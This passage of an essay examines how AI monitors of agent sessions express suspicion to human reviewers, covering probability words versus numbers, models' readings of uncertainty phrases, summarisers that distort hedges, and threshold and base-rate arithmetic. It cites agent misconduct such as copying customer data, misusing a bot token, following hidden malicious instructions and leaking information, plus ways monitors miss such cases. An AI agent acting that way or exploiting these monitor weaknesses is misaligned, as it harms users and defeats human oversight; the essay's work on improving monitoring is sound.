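Of the people given the link, 47% opened it at least once, and they did so for about two of the eight statements. About as many reported using the hover feature. Among people who used these aids at least once, average overlap rose to 44% for the link and 49% for hovering, compared with 66% for brackets. Putting the number in the sentence therefore works much better than making readers look for it.

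The overlap figures in the two experiments are not comparable. Wintle and colleagues divided the shared part by the whole span covered by the two ranges. For the reader who takes "likely" to mean 50–80%, the shared part is 20 points and the whole span, from 50 to 90, is 40, so the overlap is 50% instead of two thirds. This method gives precise readers low scores even when they are right. Someone who takes NATO's "even chance" to mean 45–55% would score 50%, although that range is entirely within the official 40–60%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalysed the data with their own measure. Agreement was higher in every format, and it was still highest with brackets.

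Both sides of this debate therefore accept that a word with a number works better than a word alone, but they disagree about whether the word contributes anything. Neither the Budescu studies nor the Wintle experiment had a group that saw only numbers, so the number in brackets could account for the whole benefit. Mandel and Irwin did have such a group and detected no loss from removing the word. But with about 300 people per format, they could easily have missed a true difference of five percentage points in either direction.

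A few other results suggest that adding a word to the number can do harm. Mandel and Irwin cite an experiment in which people overestimated the risks of a cancer treatment far more when they read a word such as "common" beside the number than when they read the number alone. The order may also matter. According to Dhami and Mandel, forecasters who wrote "unlikely, 20%" lost more credibility after a wrong forecast than those who wrote "20%, unlikely". An operator who wants to keep the word would do better to put the number first.

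In "likely (60–90%)", the range defines "likely" and adds no information about the case. Sessions at 61% and 89% get the same label, so a reviewer who would stop an agent at 75% cannot tell whether a session is above that threshold. The reviewer may also mistake 60–90% for the monitor's margin of error on that session. If the monitor has a calibrated estimate of 85%, reporting "85%" is more useful. A range makes sense when it describes uncertainty about the estimate, for example because the operator has only 40 labelled cases at that score.

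Even then, people use ranges in different ways. Dhami and Mandel describe experiments in which some readers took the top of the range as the correct value and others based their decision on the bottom. In one study, nearly half the participants waited for more information before deciding, although they had a best estimate and waiting was costly. A reviewer who waited while an agent was uploading data would lose the benefit of an early alert.

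### Three defences of words

Teigen objects to treating words as an imperfect substitute for numbers, arguing that words are easier to use, avoid false precision, and reveal something about what the speaker thinks and wants. Each point has some truth, but some apply better than others to a monitor's report.

Words are easier than numbers mostly for the writer. It's more natural for a doctor to say that a patient probably has the flu than to come up with "70%", but this doesn't apply to a monitor that already produces a score. Readers who struggle with percentages have trouble with official word lists too. In both the NATO and the US intelligence experiments, people with better number skills agreed more closely with the official meanings of the words. This is evidence against some organisations' belief that words are easier on readers who are bad with numbers.

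Words are also harder to combine than numbers. People average and multiply probabilities less accurately when they get them as words, and they often say they are guessing. If two financial analysts both call a profit "rather likely", listeners tend to conclude that it is more likely than either analyst said, whereas with two numbers they tend to take the average. Similarly, a reviewer who gets reports of "likely" from two monitors could conclude "very likely", even if both monitors have the same blind spots.

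The NATO experiment did not support the second defence of vague words, which is that they suit vague knowledge. A figure such as "73%" suggests a measurement, but a monitor's 73 may not be one. If vague words conveyed this uncertainty, readers of "likely" should have given wider ranges than readers of "60–90%". The gap between the lowest and highest estimates averaged about 32 points, with no detectable difference between formats. Readers who saw only the word were more often wrong about what the analyst meant.

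Round numbers are another way to avoid false precision. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial in a Canadian intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011, in which analysts added a score out of ten to their words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first because percentages might look scientifically calculated, but they got used to the numbers, and the practice drew more attention to the judgements. A monitor could likewise report "about 7 in 10". Rounding doesn't turn an unchecked score into a probability, so the display should still label it a score.

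The third defence concerns what researchers call directionality. "There is a chance that the agent had permission" and "it is doubtful that the agent had permission" can describe the same probability, but the first draws attention to reasons why it might have had permission and the second to reasons why it might not. Adding "because" to the end of each sentence shows the difference, since the two need opposite explanations.

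Two phrases that readers take to mean about the same probability can lead to very different decisions. Teigen and a colleague asked people whether they would advise a migraine patient to try a new and controversial treatment. Nearly everyone said yes when told there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when told it was "quite uncertain" that it would. People took both phrases to mean a probability of roughly 30–35%. Of those given only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

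Teigen sees this as information that numbers lack. That is often true between a doctor and a patient, because the doctor may have good reasons for leaning one way and may choose a phrase to convey them. The same effect is risky in a monitor's report, where a change of phrase could move reviewers towards blocking or dismissing a session without telling them anything new about it. Dhami and Mandel cite an experiment in which people took more precautions against a climate-related event when its risk was described in phrases that pointed towards it happening. They also took more unnecessary precautions, which is equivalent to a reviewer stopping more harmless sessions.

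*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) compared forecasts stated in words with forecasts stated in numbers. In its second experiment, 601 people read a financial advisor's forecast about whether a stock would rise substantially. People who read "likely" or "unlikely" found the advisor's implied recommendation clearer than the probability, while those who read "about a 75% chance" or "about a 25% chance" found the reverse. Collins and Mandel conclude that experts should give forecasts as numbers and offer advice separately, with reasons. A monitor's report could therefore give a probability such as "30%" and then, on its own line, suggest asking the engineer about permission.

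The wording also affected how much people trusted the advisor afterwards. After a low forecast, the advisor who had said "about a 25% chance" was seen as more credible than the one who had said "unlikely" if the stock rose, and less credible if it did not. The format made no difference for high forecasts. If reviewers react the same way, their trust in a monitor will depend partly on whether it uses words or numbers, even when its accuracy is unchanged.

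Numbers can also draw a reader's attention to one outcome. "A 30% chance of sabotage" mentions sabotage but leaves the reader to work out the 70% chance of something else. When Teigen asked people to complete sentences about a 30% chance of success, they gave reasons for success about as often as reasons against it. This effect is weaker than with "doubtful" or "some possibility", and an operator can offset it by giving both figures.

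### Who prefers which format

People tend to prefer stating probabilities in words but receiving them as numbers, which researchers call the preference paradox. Writing "likely" takes less effort than settling on 70%, and the word is hard to prove wrong afterwards. But the reader has to act on the forecast, and the ambiguity makes that harder.

Doctors favour numbers more when a drug's side effect is severe, and readers care less about getting a number when the probability itself is uncertain.

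The operator of an AI monitor chooses the format in which it reports probabilities, and the usual reasons for preferring words become weak or even suspect. The operator can check "70%" against outcomes, but can check "likely" only if the word stands for a fixed range of probabilities. If the words are undefined, both the operator and the reviewers will find it harder to discover that the monitor is badly calibrated.

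### Where words run out

Harris, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks Is Unlikely to Exist*, tried to build a better word list for surgeons but abandoned the attempt partway through. They surveyed 49 ear, nose and throat surgeons in England, most of whom (57%) said they usually told patients about risks in words. The surgeons listed 84 different expressions, 56 of which were each given by only one surgeon. The researchers then asked surgeons and members of the public what numbers the ten most common expressions stood for. The public gave higher numbers for all ten, so a patient might refuse a useful operation after taking "rare" to mean a higher risk than the surgeon intended.

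In the third study, Harris and colleagues showed members of the public ten probabilities from 0.01% to 60% and asked for a word or phrase to describe each. Only 14 of 94 people gave ten different answers. Eighteen people answered "unlikely" for a 10% risk, and 17 gave the same answer for a 0.1% risk, which is a hundred times smaller. The researchers had planned a fourth study to test an improved list of phrases, but the third study did not produce one.

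Monitors that look for rare and serious behaviour produce probabilities in the same low range. About 50 of 1,000 alerts with a 5% probability would be real problems, compared with about one of 1,000 alerts with a 0.1% probability. Both probabilities are "highly unlikely" in NATO's table. If the suspected behaviour is severe enough, a reviewer might well open every 5% alert but only a sample of the 0.1% alerts.

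The labels "high" and "low" can mislead readers too. Teigen describes a proposed official scale on which any medical risk above 1% counts as high, whereas students and doctors take "high risk" to mean about 40–50%. In another study, people rated complications that affect 2 in 1,000 patients as worse when they were labelled "high risk" than when they were labelled "low risk", even though the number was given both times. A reviewer who sees "high (2%)" from a monitor may react more to the word than to the number.

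Harris and colleagues note, as an objection to their own conclusion, that people may lack separate words for 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 because the difference would rarely change what they do. If patients would make the same decision at both levels, five words could be enough. A few labels could also be enough for a reviewer with only a few possible actions, provided that each label calls for a different one. A label such as "check today" would then be less misleading than "likely", because it names the action without implying a probability.

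### Readers who see the same label every day

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who read one or a few forecasts and said what they thought the writer meant. They got no practice and did not find out whether the forecast events happened. Reviewers of AI work may instead be specialists who see the same labels hundreds of times and learn which flags were correct.

The type of reader seems to matter. Wintle and colleagues' volunteers, who had signed up to hear about a research project, put 59% of their best estimates in the right range without seeing a table. Mandel and Irwin's paid panel put 39.9% in the right range after seeing one. The two studies used different forecasts and ranges, so differences between the readers may not explain the whole gap. Still, a motivated reviewer could well do better with words than the NATO results suggest.

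Professional experience alone does not ensure that people interpret probability phrases consistently. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that weather forecasters, who learn to associate particular phrases with particular numbers, vary as much as other people when the context changes. Ho and colleagues compared the readings of 27 British intelligence analysts with the official list of the UK's Defence Intelligence. Only 24% of their readings of "probably" fell inside the list's range of 55–70%. A list based on how Canadian analysts used the words did better, with 79% agreement across all its phrases compared with about 56% for the British list. Some of that gain came from wider ranges, which are easier to match but less precise. For "unlikely", the British range was only 15–20%, while the range based on Canadian usage was 20–40%.

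Giving professionals numbers might have drawbacks that don't show up in tests of understanding, such as making them overconfident. In one study of national security officials, cited by Dhami and Mandel, those who got precise numbers did not become overconfident or make riskier decisions than those who got words. They were more willing to gather further information, which was the right response in that situation.

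None of these studies tested what happens when people make the same kind of decision repeatedly and learn the outcomes. A reviewer who has handled 200 flags marked "likely", of which 50 were real, has good reason to treat the word as meaning 25%, whatever range the official table gives. With enough feedback, a word alone might work about as well as a number. But new reviewers don't have that knowledge, and it goes out of date when the operator changes the monitor's model or prompt without changing the label.

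## When the writer of the label is a language model

Reviewers can learn from experience how often a monitor is right when it says "likely", but only if it uses the word consistently. A label chosen by a language model can mislead reviewers because the model may attach a different probability to "likely" than people do, or because its choice of word may have little to do with its confidence.

### How models read probability words

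Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 123 survey respondents on how they interpret expressions of probability. GPT-4's interpretations differed significantly from people's for 12 of 17 expressions, and the medians for "likely" were 15 points apart. The medians were the same for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

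Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times what probability each of 11 expressions stood for, and compared the averages with a summary of 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. The 37% averages over people who disagree, since some take "possible" to mean close to zero and others take it to mean about 50%.

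Models also gave most of the other words higher probabilities than people did. Averaged across "likely" and "unlikely", the readings were about 48% for models and 43% for people. If a monitor chooses words the way it reads them, reviewers will infer a slightly lower risk than it estimated. That error is small compared with how much people disagree with each other about what the words mean.

Some models are inconsistent even when interpreting their own words. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. If 30 becomes "unlikely" and "unlikely" becomes 20, the error is 10 points. A model that uses only a few values has to round, so some error is unavoidable. With k evenly spaced values, each covers a stretch 100/k points wide, and the average distance to the middle of the stretch is a quarter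 of that, or 25/k points. By comparison, a model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average.

The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.0 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Four small models, including GPT-5.4 nano at 26.8, did worse than if they had always answered 50. These larger errors matter to operators who use a small, cheap model to screen every session. Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent but no closer to people's, and it caused some strange mistakes. In one trial, gpt-oss-20b put "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing.

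### How models use the words about their own answers

A model that can define "likely" correctly may still misuse it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had models include phrases of uncertainty in their answers to questions. An algorithm then gave each phrase a value from 0 to 1 so that the average value of the phrases in an answer best predicted whether the answer was right. The researchers compared these values with average human readings of 115 phrases, collected from earlier studies.

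On a set of science questions, GPT-4o differed most from people on "likely", which had a value of 0.00 for GPT-4o and 0.66 for people. "Very likely" had 0.36 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for people, and "almost certain" had 0.68 and 0.92. These values describe how phrases went together with right and wrong answers in one set of questions, so they don't show that GPT-4o says "likely" when it means "impossible". They also change drastically between sets. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, "not completely confident" had a value of 0.76 on the science questions and 0.003 on medical ones, where "likely" had 0.997. The values are less stable when phrases are rare, and because the prompt told the models to include such phrases, some probably didn't express the model's confidence.

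The phrases did carry some information. When Duan and colleagues scored answers with the human readings, the scores separated right from wrong answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.41 with the human readings and about 0.6 with the fitted values.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether each model is at least consistent in its own use of uncertainty phrases. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was 80% sure, an operator could learn to read "perhaps" as 80%. They measured a model's confidence in a statement by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many did not contradict the statement. They then averaged this confidence over all statements containing a given phrase,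 for 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

The averages carried over fairly well to new questions of the same kind but less well to other kinds. For GPT-5, the typical error grew from 0.11 to 0.26. The phrases also clustered in a narrow band of confidence, so the choice between them conveyed little. The order of the phrases seemed more stable, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedged and unhedged statements. Without the unhedged statements, the correlation between the rankings on different question sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. So an operator who has worked out what a monitor's "probably" means in coding sessions can't assume it means the same in customer-service sessions.

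Reviewers may rely too much on unhedged statements. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports that people rely on plain answers even more than on answers with a phrase such as "I'm sure". Yet models rarely hedge unless the prompt asks them to. When the researchers asked for such phrases, about 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers in English were wrong, and 18% of those in Mandarin. A monitor that writes "the agent had no permission" may therefore sound surer than one that writes "I'm sure the agent had no permission".

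### When one monitor summarises another

Larger monitoring systems may use one model to read transcripts and another to summarize the findings for reviewers. The second model has to report the first model's confidence, but its own assessment can distort that report.

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested how models and people interpret words such as "likely". They gave ten models and 94 people sentences of the form "Maria believes it is likely that..." and asked how probable the speaker thought the statement was. For statements that nobody could know to be true or false, such as one about how many pets Maria's boss has, seven of the models matched the typical human reading better than the average individual did.

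The researchers then used easy trivia statements, half true and half false. The right answer shouldn't depend on whether the statement is true, because the question is about the speaker's belief. But the six best models gave the same words a probability 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. The same thing happened when ChatGPT wrote headlines about two studies that each called their finding "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" humans are the main driver of climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccines and autism.

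A summary of a monitor's report needs to keep the original level of suspicion, although readers may be glad that ChatGPT played down the vaccine claim. Suppose the first monitor reads a whole session and writes, "It is possible that the agent copied customer data." A second monitor that sees only this sentence may pass the finding on as a remote concern if it rates data theft by a coding agent as unlikely. The reviewer will then take this for the first monitor's judgement. Models probably rate rare and serious misconduct as least likely, so the distortion could be worst in the cases that matter most. The experiment used models from 2024 and did not test monitors, but an operator can easily run the same check by giving a summariser identically hedged claims about plausible and implausible misconduct.

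Rewriting also tends to make claims sound more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase or rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Paraphrasing changed the expressed certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the medical ones. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. The changes to medical sentences accumulated with repeated rewriting. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of these sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The percentages are uncertain because another model judged the changes in certainty, and the people who checked a sample often disagreed with each other.

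Instructions in the prompt reduced these changes but did not eliminate them. It is safer for ordinary software to copy the first monitor's score and key sentence into the final report unchanged. Where a model has to summarise, *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for clinical text, offers useful measures. It counts how many uncertain findings keep their level of uncertainty in a summary, how many become flat assertions, how many move part of the way towards certainty, and how many become more hedged.

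### Free wording and fixed tables

An operator can let the monitor choose its own words, or have it output a number that software converts to a word using a fixed table. The earlier case, in which an agent took a bot's token and read Slack messages, shows the difference.

If the monitor can choose its own wording, it might write "The agent likely lacked permission" on one run and "It is possible that the agent lacked permission" on another, given the same evidence. Based on the human averages that Duan and colleagues collected, a typical reader would take the first sentence to mean a probability of about 66% and the second about 46%. A reviewer who pauses agents when the probability reaches 60% would therefore pause this one only after the first report.

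With a fixed table, the monitor returns a score such as 0.7 and the software looks up the matching word. The table below comes from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) and is based on a review of how people use such words. The last column adds the human averages from Duan and colleagues.

| Score | Word | Average human reading |
|---|---|---:|
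| 0–0.10 | Impossible | 0% |
| 0.10–0.20 | Almost impossible | 8% |
| 0.20–0.30 | Unlikely | 20% |
| 0.30–0.40 | Somewhat doubtful | 30% |
| 0.40–0.55 | Possible | 46% |
| 0.55–0.70 | Likely | 66% |
| 0.70–0.80 | Quite likely | 72% |
| 0.80–0.90 | Very likely | 85% |
| 0.90–1.00 | Certain | 96% |

A score on a boundary gets the lower word, so 0.7 becomes "likely". Every session that scores 0.7 gets the same word, whatever its subject and whichever model scored it. This makes the labels comparable and lets the operator check them against outcomes. The score can still vary between runs, and at 0.71 the label would change to "quite likely". Using fewer, wider levels makes such changes rarer, and showing the number beside the word makes them harmless.

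The table can't correct a wrong score. If 0.7 means 25% in practice, as in the earlier example, the right word is "unlikely". The operator should correct the score before looking up the word. Otherwise, the table will give every session with that score the same wrong label.

A table also doesn't ensure that reviewers understand the words as intended, as the NATO experiment showed. In Eikema and colleagues' table, the average probability people assign to a word falls inside the table's range for "possible" and the words above it. The words below "possible" mostly suggest a lower probability than the score. A 15% chance of data theft would appear as "almost impossible", which people take to mean about 8%, and an 8% chance would appear as "impossible". The table was designed for answers to trivia questions, where this does little harm. In a monitor that looks for rare and serious behaviour,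 understating the probability could lead reviewers to dismiss cases they should open.

How people read a probability word also depends on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer et al., 2025) cites experiments in which people took the same expression to mean a higher probability for common events than for rare ones, and for severe outcomes than for mild ones. A reviewer may therefore take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability next to "deleted the backups" than next to "skipped a test", even if both scores are 0.25.

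Fleiner and Vennekens (2024) propose in *Towards Effective Management of Verbal Probability Expressions Using a Co-Learning Approach* that the software adapt to its users instead. It would learn what each person means by each word, reply with the corresponding number, and continue until everyone was comfortable with numbers alone. They illustrate the idea with a fictional phone-repair technician and have not tested it. Separate definitions for each reviewer would confuse a team discussing a case if one person's "likely" meant the same as another's "possible". A more practical idea comes from the European Food Safety Authority's table, which lets experts decline to give a probability. A monitor could do the same when part of a transcript is missing.

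The one advantage of free wording is that the monitor can state which part of a finding is uncertain. In the token case, the agent clearly read the messages, but it is unclear whether it had permission, and a single "likely" doesn't distinguish between the two claims. An operator can keep this advantage by having the monitor score each claim separately and using the table to convert each score into words.

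### Training models to hedge faithfully

A model can also learn to choose words that match its confidence. Eikema and colleagues had a model answer each of 5,654 factual questions ten times. For each answer, they calculated the share of the other nine that did not contradict it, looked up the word for that share in the table above, and had a second model work the word into the answer. If about 85% of the other answers were compatible with "Woody Allen directed the film", the second model would add "very likely" to that answer. They then trained the original model on the rewritten answers so that it would produce the right word in a single attempt.

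They compared how certain an answer sounded with how consistent the model's answers were, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that sounds completely certain but has a consistency of 0.4 scores 1 − |1 − 0.4| = 0.4. The final figure averages these scores over ten bands of consistency, so that the most common band can't dominate. Perfect agreement gives 1, and wording unrelated to consistency gives about 0.5.

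OLMo 2 13B, an open model, scored 0.52 before training and 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty. Training raised the score to 0.78, and the model did nearly as well on two other sets of questions. The share of questions it answered correctly fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9%. A different set of nine words worked equally well (0.80), so the method does not depend on one vocabulary.

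"Faithful" here means that the model's stated confidence matches how consistently it gives an answer, whether or not the answer is right. If a monitor makes the same mistaken accusation every time, this training will teach it to call the accusation "certain". The experiments also covered short answers that nearly always made a single claim, whereas a monitor's report may contain a dozen.

A version that predicted confidence as a number scored 0.81, slightly better than the one that used words. An operator who needs only one label per case therefore gains little from training a model to write the word, since a table can convert the number into a word. Training would be more useful for long reports in which each claim needs its own hedge, but Eikema and colleagues did not test those.

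## Where to set the thresholds, and what a flag then means

Even with well-calibrated scores, operators have to decide which sessions people should read. They usually set one or more thresholds and give sessions that score above each one a label such as "high". How often a "high" flag is correct depends on the threshold and the base rate as well as the monitor's quality.

### A rule based on costs

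Let c be the cost of reviewing one session and B the benefit of catching a real problem, in the same units. If P is the probability that a session contains a real problem, reviewing it brings an average benefit of P × B. The review is worthwhile if this is more than c, which means

P > c/B.

Suppose a review takes ten minutes and catching a real problem is worth 500 minutes of a reviewer's time. Then c/B is 2%, so the operator should send a reviewer any session with a 3% chance of containing a real problem, even though it has a 97% chance of being harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes the same choice at a bank, which may refuse a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

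The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every real problem they read. If they recognise only 80%, the benefit falls to 0.8B and the threshold rises from 2% to 2.5%. The rule also counts the reviewer's time for every alarm, true or false. Counting it only for false alarms would measure costs from inconsistent starting points, which Elkan warns is a common mistake. For example, in a well-known set of loan data, refusing a good customer costs 1 and refusing a bad one costs nothing, although the bank keeps its money either way.

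To apply the rule to a raw score, it helps to separate what the monitor adds from what the operator knew beforehand. The likelihood ratio, L, is how many times more common a score is among real problems than among harmless sessions. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a real problem before the monitor has looked by L to get the odds afterwards, where odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. With a base rate of p, the rule P > c/B becomes

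L > [(1 − p)/p] × [c/(B − c)].

The first bracket is the odds against a real problem before we see the monitor's score. The second is the threshold c/B converted to odds. With a base rate of 0.2% and a threshold of 2%, L has to exceed 499 × 1/49, or about 10. With a base rate of 2% and the same threshold, L only has to exceed 1, so any score that makes a problem more likely would justify a review.

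B varies from case to case. If catching an agent that overstated its confidence is worth five reviews, the threshold for that behaviour is 20%, whereas a leak of customer data that is worth 500 reviews to catch has a threshold of 0.2%. It therefore makes sense to set separate thresholds for different severity levels. Nearly all the flags for the worst behaviour may be false even when the operator has chosen the threshold well.

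B also falls once the harm is done. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a simulated session in which a user splits an attack on a company into innocent-looking requests. The agent agrees to send a phishing email at message 25 and mails stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 25 could prevent most of the harm, while a flag at message 71 can only help with the clean-up. When the researchers gave credit only for flags between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack, all their monitors did poorly on attacks split up like this. A lower threshold may produce the first flag earlier, but it can also interrupt the agent before the agent has done anything wrong.

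### One monitor with two thresholds

Suppose an operator monitors 10,000 sessions, of which 20 contain real problems, so the base rate is 0.2%. The operator is considering a strict threshold, with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and a loose one, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| | Real problems flagged | False flags | All flags | Share of flags that are real |
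|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict threshold | 12 | 50 | 62 | 19% |
| Loose threshold | 18 | 499 | 517 | 3.5% |

The operator could also use both thresholds, labeling sessions above the strict one "high" and those between the two "medium". The "medium" level contains 6 real problems and about 449 harmless sessions, so only 1.3% of its flags point to real problems. The remaining 9,483 sessions contain the other 2 real problems.

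About four out of five "high" flags are false, so "high" here does not mean "probably real". In NATO's table, the 19% probability that a "high" flag is real counts as "unlikely", and the 1.3% probability for a "medium" flag counts as "highly unlikely". At a sensitivity of 60%, the false-positive rate would have to fall below about 0.12% for most "high" flags to be real. The label is still useful for deciding what to read first, because a "high" flag is almost 15 times as likely to be real as a "medium" one. An operator could avoid the misunderstanding by calling the levels "read first" and "read if time allows", or by printing "about 1 in 5 are real" beside "high".

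The figures also show why an operator should apply the threshold to each level separately. If catching a real problem is worth 50 reviews, a level is worth reading in full when at least 2% of its flags are real. Only 6 of the 455 "medium" sessions are real problems, about 1.3%, so reading them all takes 455 reviews and brings a benefit worth 300. Reading the 62 "high" sessions brings a benefit worth 600. The loose setting flags both levels, and its overall rate of 3.5% is above the threshold only because it includes the "high" sessions, which the strict setting would have flagged anyway. The operator should read the "medium" level in full only if catching a problem is worth more than about 76 reviews.

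These sensitivities and false-positive rates are invented, but published monitors have done both better and worse. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. One that combined activations with the text caught 64% of high-stakes requests with a false-positive rate of 0.7%. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a monitor based on a small open model caught 34% of misaligned behaviour at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and 44% at 2%. With a sensitivity of 34%, the "high" level in the example would contain about 7 real problems and 50 false flags, so 12% of its flags would be real.

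AUROC is a poor guide to these results because it covers every threshold, including many that would flag far too much to review. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 for spotting attempts in which an agent would follow a malicious instruction hidden in its data, but at a threshold intended to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases with such an attempt. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) compared two language-model monitors with a filter that calculates its score from a formula. The monitors had the higher AUROC, 0.96 against 0.90, but only 72% and 74% of their flags were correct, compared with 98% of the filter's. About 12% of the decisions were violations, and these percentages would fall sharply if only 0.2% were.

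### Why a score of 90% can mean 2%

Test sets usually contain a much higher share of real problems than live activity does, because a test with only two real problems would have too few to measure sensitivity well. Suppose an operator calibrates a monitor on 500 real problems and 500 harmless sessions, and 90% of the sessions that score 90% are real problems. The odds of a real problem were 1 to 1 before scoring and 9 to 1 afterwards, so the score has a likelihood ratio of 9. In live use at a base rate of 0.2%, the odds start at 1 to 499. The same score raises them to 9 to 499, a probability of about 1.8%.

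To correct any score, let q be the calibrated probability from the test set, t the share of real problems in the test set, and p the base rate in live use. The corrected probability is

q′ = q × p × (1 − t) / [q × p × (1 − t) + (1 − q) × t × (1 − p)].

For this score, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.0009. The denominator is that plus 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.998 = 0.0499, so the result is 0.0009/0.0508, or 1.8%. Elkan proves an equivalent formula. The table below gives the results for other scores from a half-and-half test set.

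| Score on the test set | Meaning at a base rate of 2% | Meaning at a base rate of 0.2% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 16% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 67% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 67% |

When the base rate is low, differences at the very top of the scale matter most. A session scored at 99% is probably harmless, while one scored at 99.9% is probably harmful, but a monitor that answers in whole percentages can't express that difference. Models also tend to bunch their answers on a few round numbers, which makes the problem worse.

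Other fields have the same problem. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), which covers the mathematics of detecting AI-written text, gives an example in which the share of flags that are correct rises from about 16% to 95% solely because AI-written essays become more common. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) recommends the same correction for medical tests developed on data in which patients with a rare disease are over-represented. Applying it doesn't require retraining.

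The correction works only if the base rate is the sole difference between the test set and live use. If planted problems are easier to spot than real ones, the likelihood ratio will be too high, and so will the corrected probability. The formula also needs an estimate of p, the base rate in live use, which is uncertain when problems are rare. If p is 0.1% instead of 0.2%, the score of 90% corresponds to a 0.9% chance of a real problem instead of 1.8%. An operator who knows p only roughly could show the reviewer "about 1–2%", or report how often past flags with that score were real.

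When problems are this rare, a flag from one monitor may not make a real problem probable, but a second check can help. Suppose a second monitor reads the 517 sessions above the loose threshold and passes on 80% of the real problems and 5% of the harmless sessions. Reviewers would receive about 14 real problems and 25 false flags, so 37% of the flags would be real. They would read fewer sessions than under the strict threshold and find more problems. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because monitors tend to make the same mistakes.

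The AI company Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages for cybersecurity incidents involving tests with internet access. A simple scan for signs such as public web addresses flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9%, and Anthropic's Claude model then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents the company already knew about. People reviewing the scan's output directly would have had more than two million transcripts to read for each incident.

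### Steps, sessions and false-alarm rates

A false-positive rate is hard to interpret unless the operator says what it is a share of, such as steps or sessions. If a monitor checks an agent after each step and wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, a harmless session with ten steps has a 40% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40), and one with 20 steps has a 64% chance. Gao gives these figures, which assume that each step is independent.

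Flags tend to cluster in the same sessions. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests detectors for agents that give in and leak information. At a nominal 5% flag rate per call, about 69% of episodes would have had at least one flag if the flags had been independent, but only 59% did. A rate of 59% may be acceptable if each flag only sends one call to a reviewer, but it would be far too high if each flag stopped the agent. With the threshold set to halt at most one in 20 episodes in which the agent refused, the paper's main detector caught only 10 of 38 leaking episodes.

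The 0.5% in the worked example is a share of sessions. To meet that rate with 20 independent checks per session, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 0.025% of steps.

The operator also needs enough harmless cases to set a threshold with any confidence. The strictest threshold that a set of test cases can support is the highest score among its harmless cases. With the threshold set there, the risk that the true false-positive rate exceeds a limit α is at most 5% if the number of harmless cases m satisfies (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05. According to Gao, a 5% limit requires 59 independent harmless cases. The same formula gives 598 for the 0.5% limit in the example. Harmless sessions are easy to find, but ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten cases because they aren't independent.

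Even with enough test cases, a threshold can give more false alarms than planned if live activity differs from those cases. Gao used one group of tasks to set thresholds that should have kept the false-alarm rate to at most 10%, with 95% confidence. On new tasks from the same benchmark, the rate was between 18.7% and 20.0% for the three main monitors, so an operator who had planned for 100 false flags a day would have received nearly 200.

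### A fixed threshold or a fixed budget

An operator can fix the amount of review instead of the threshold, for example by sending people the top 1% of scores. Pramod and colleagues argue that operators actually choose a setting based on their review capacity. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a second stage removes false positives and passes about 50 sessions a week to researchers.

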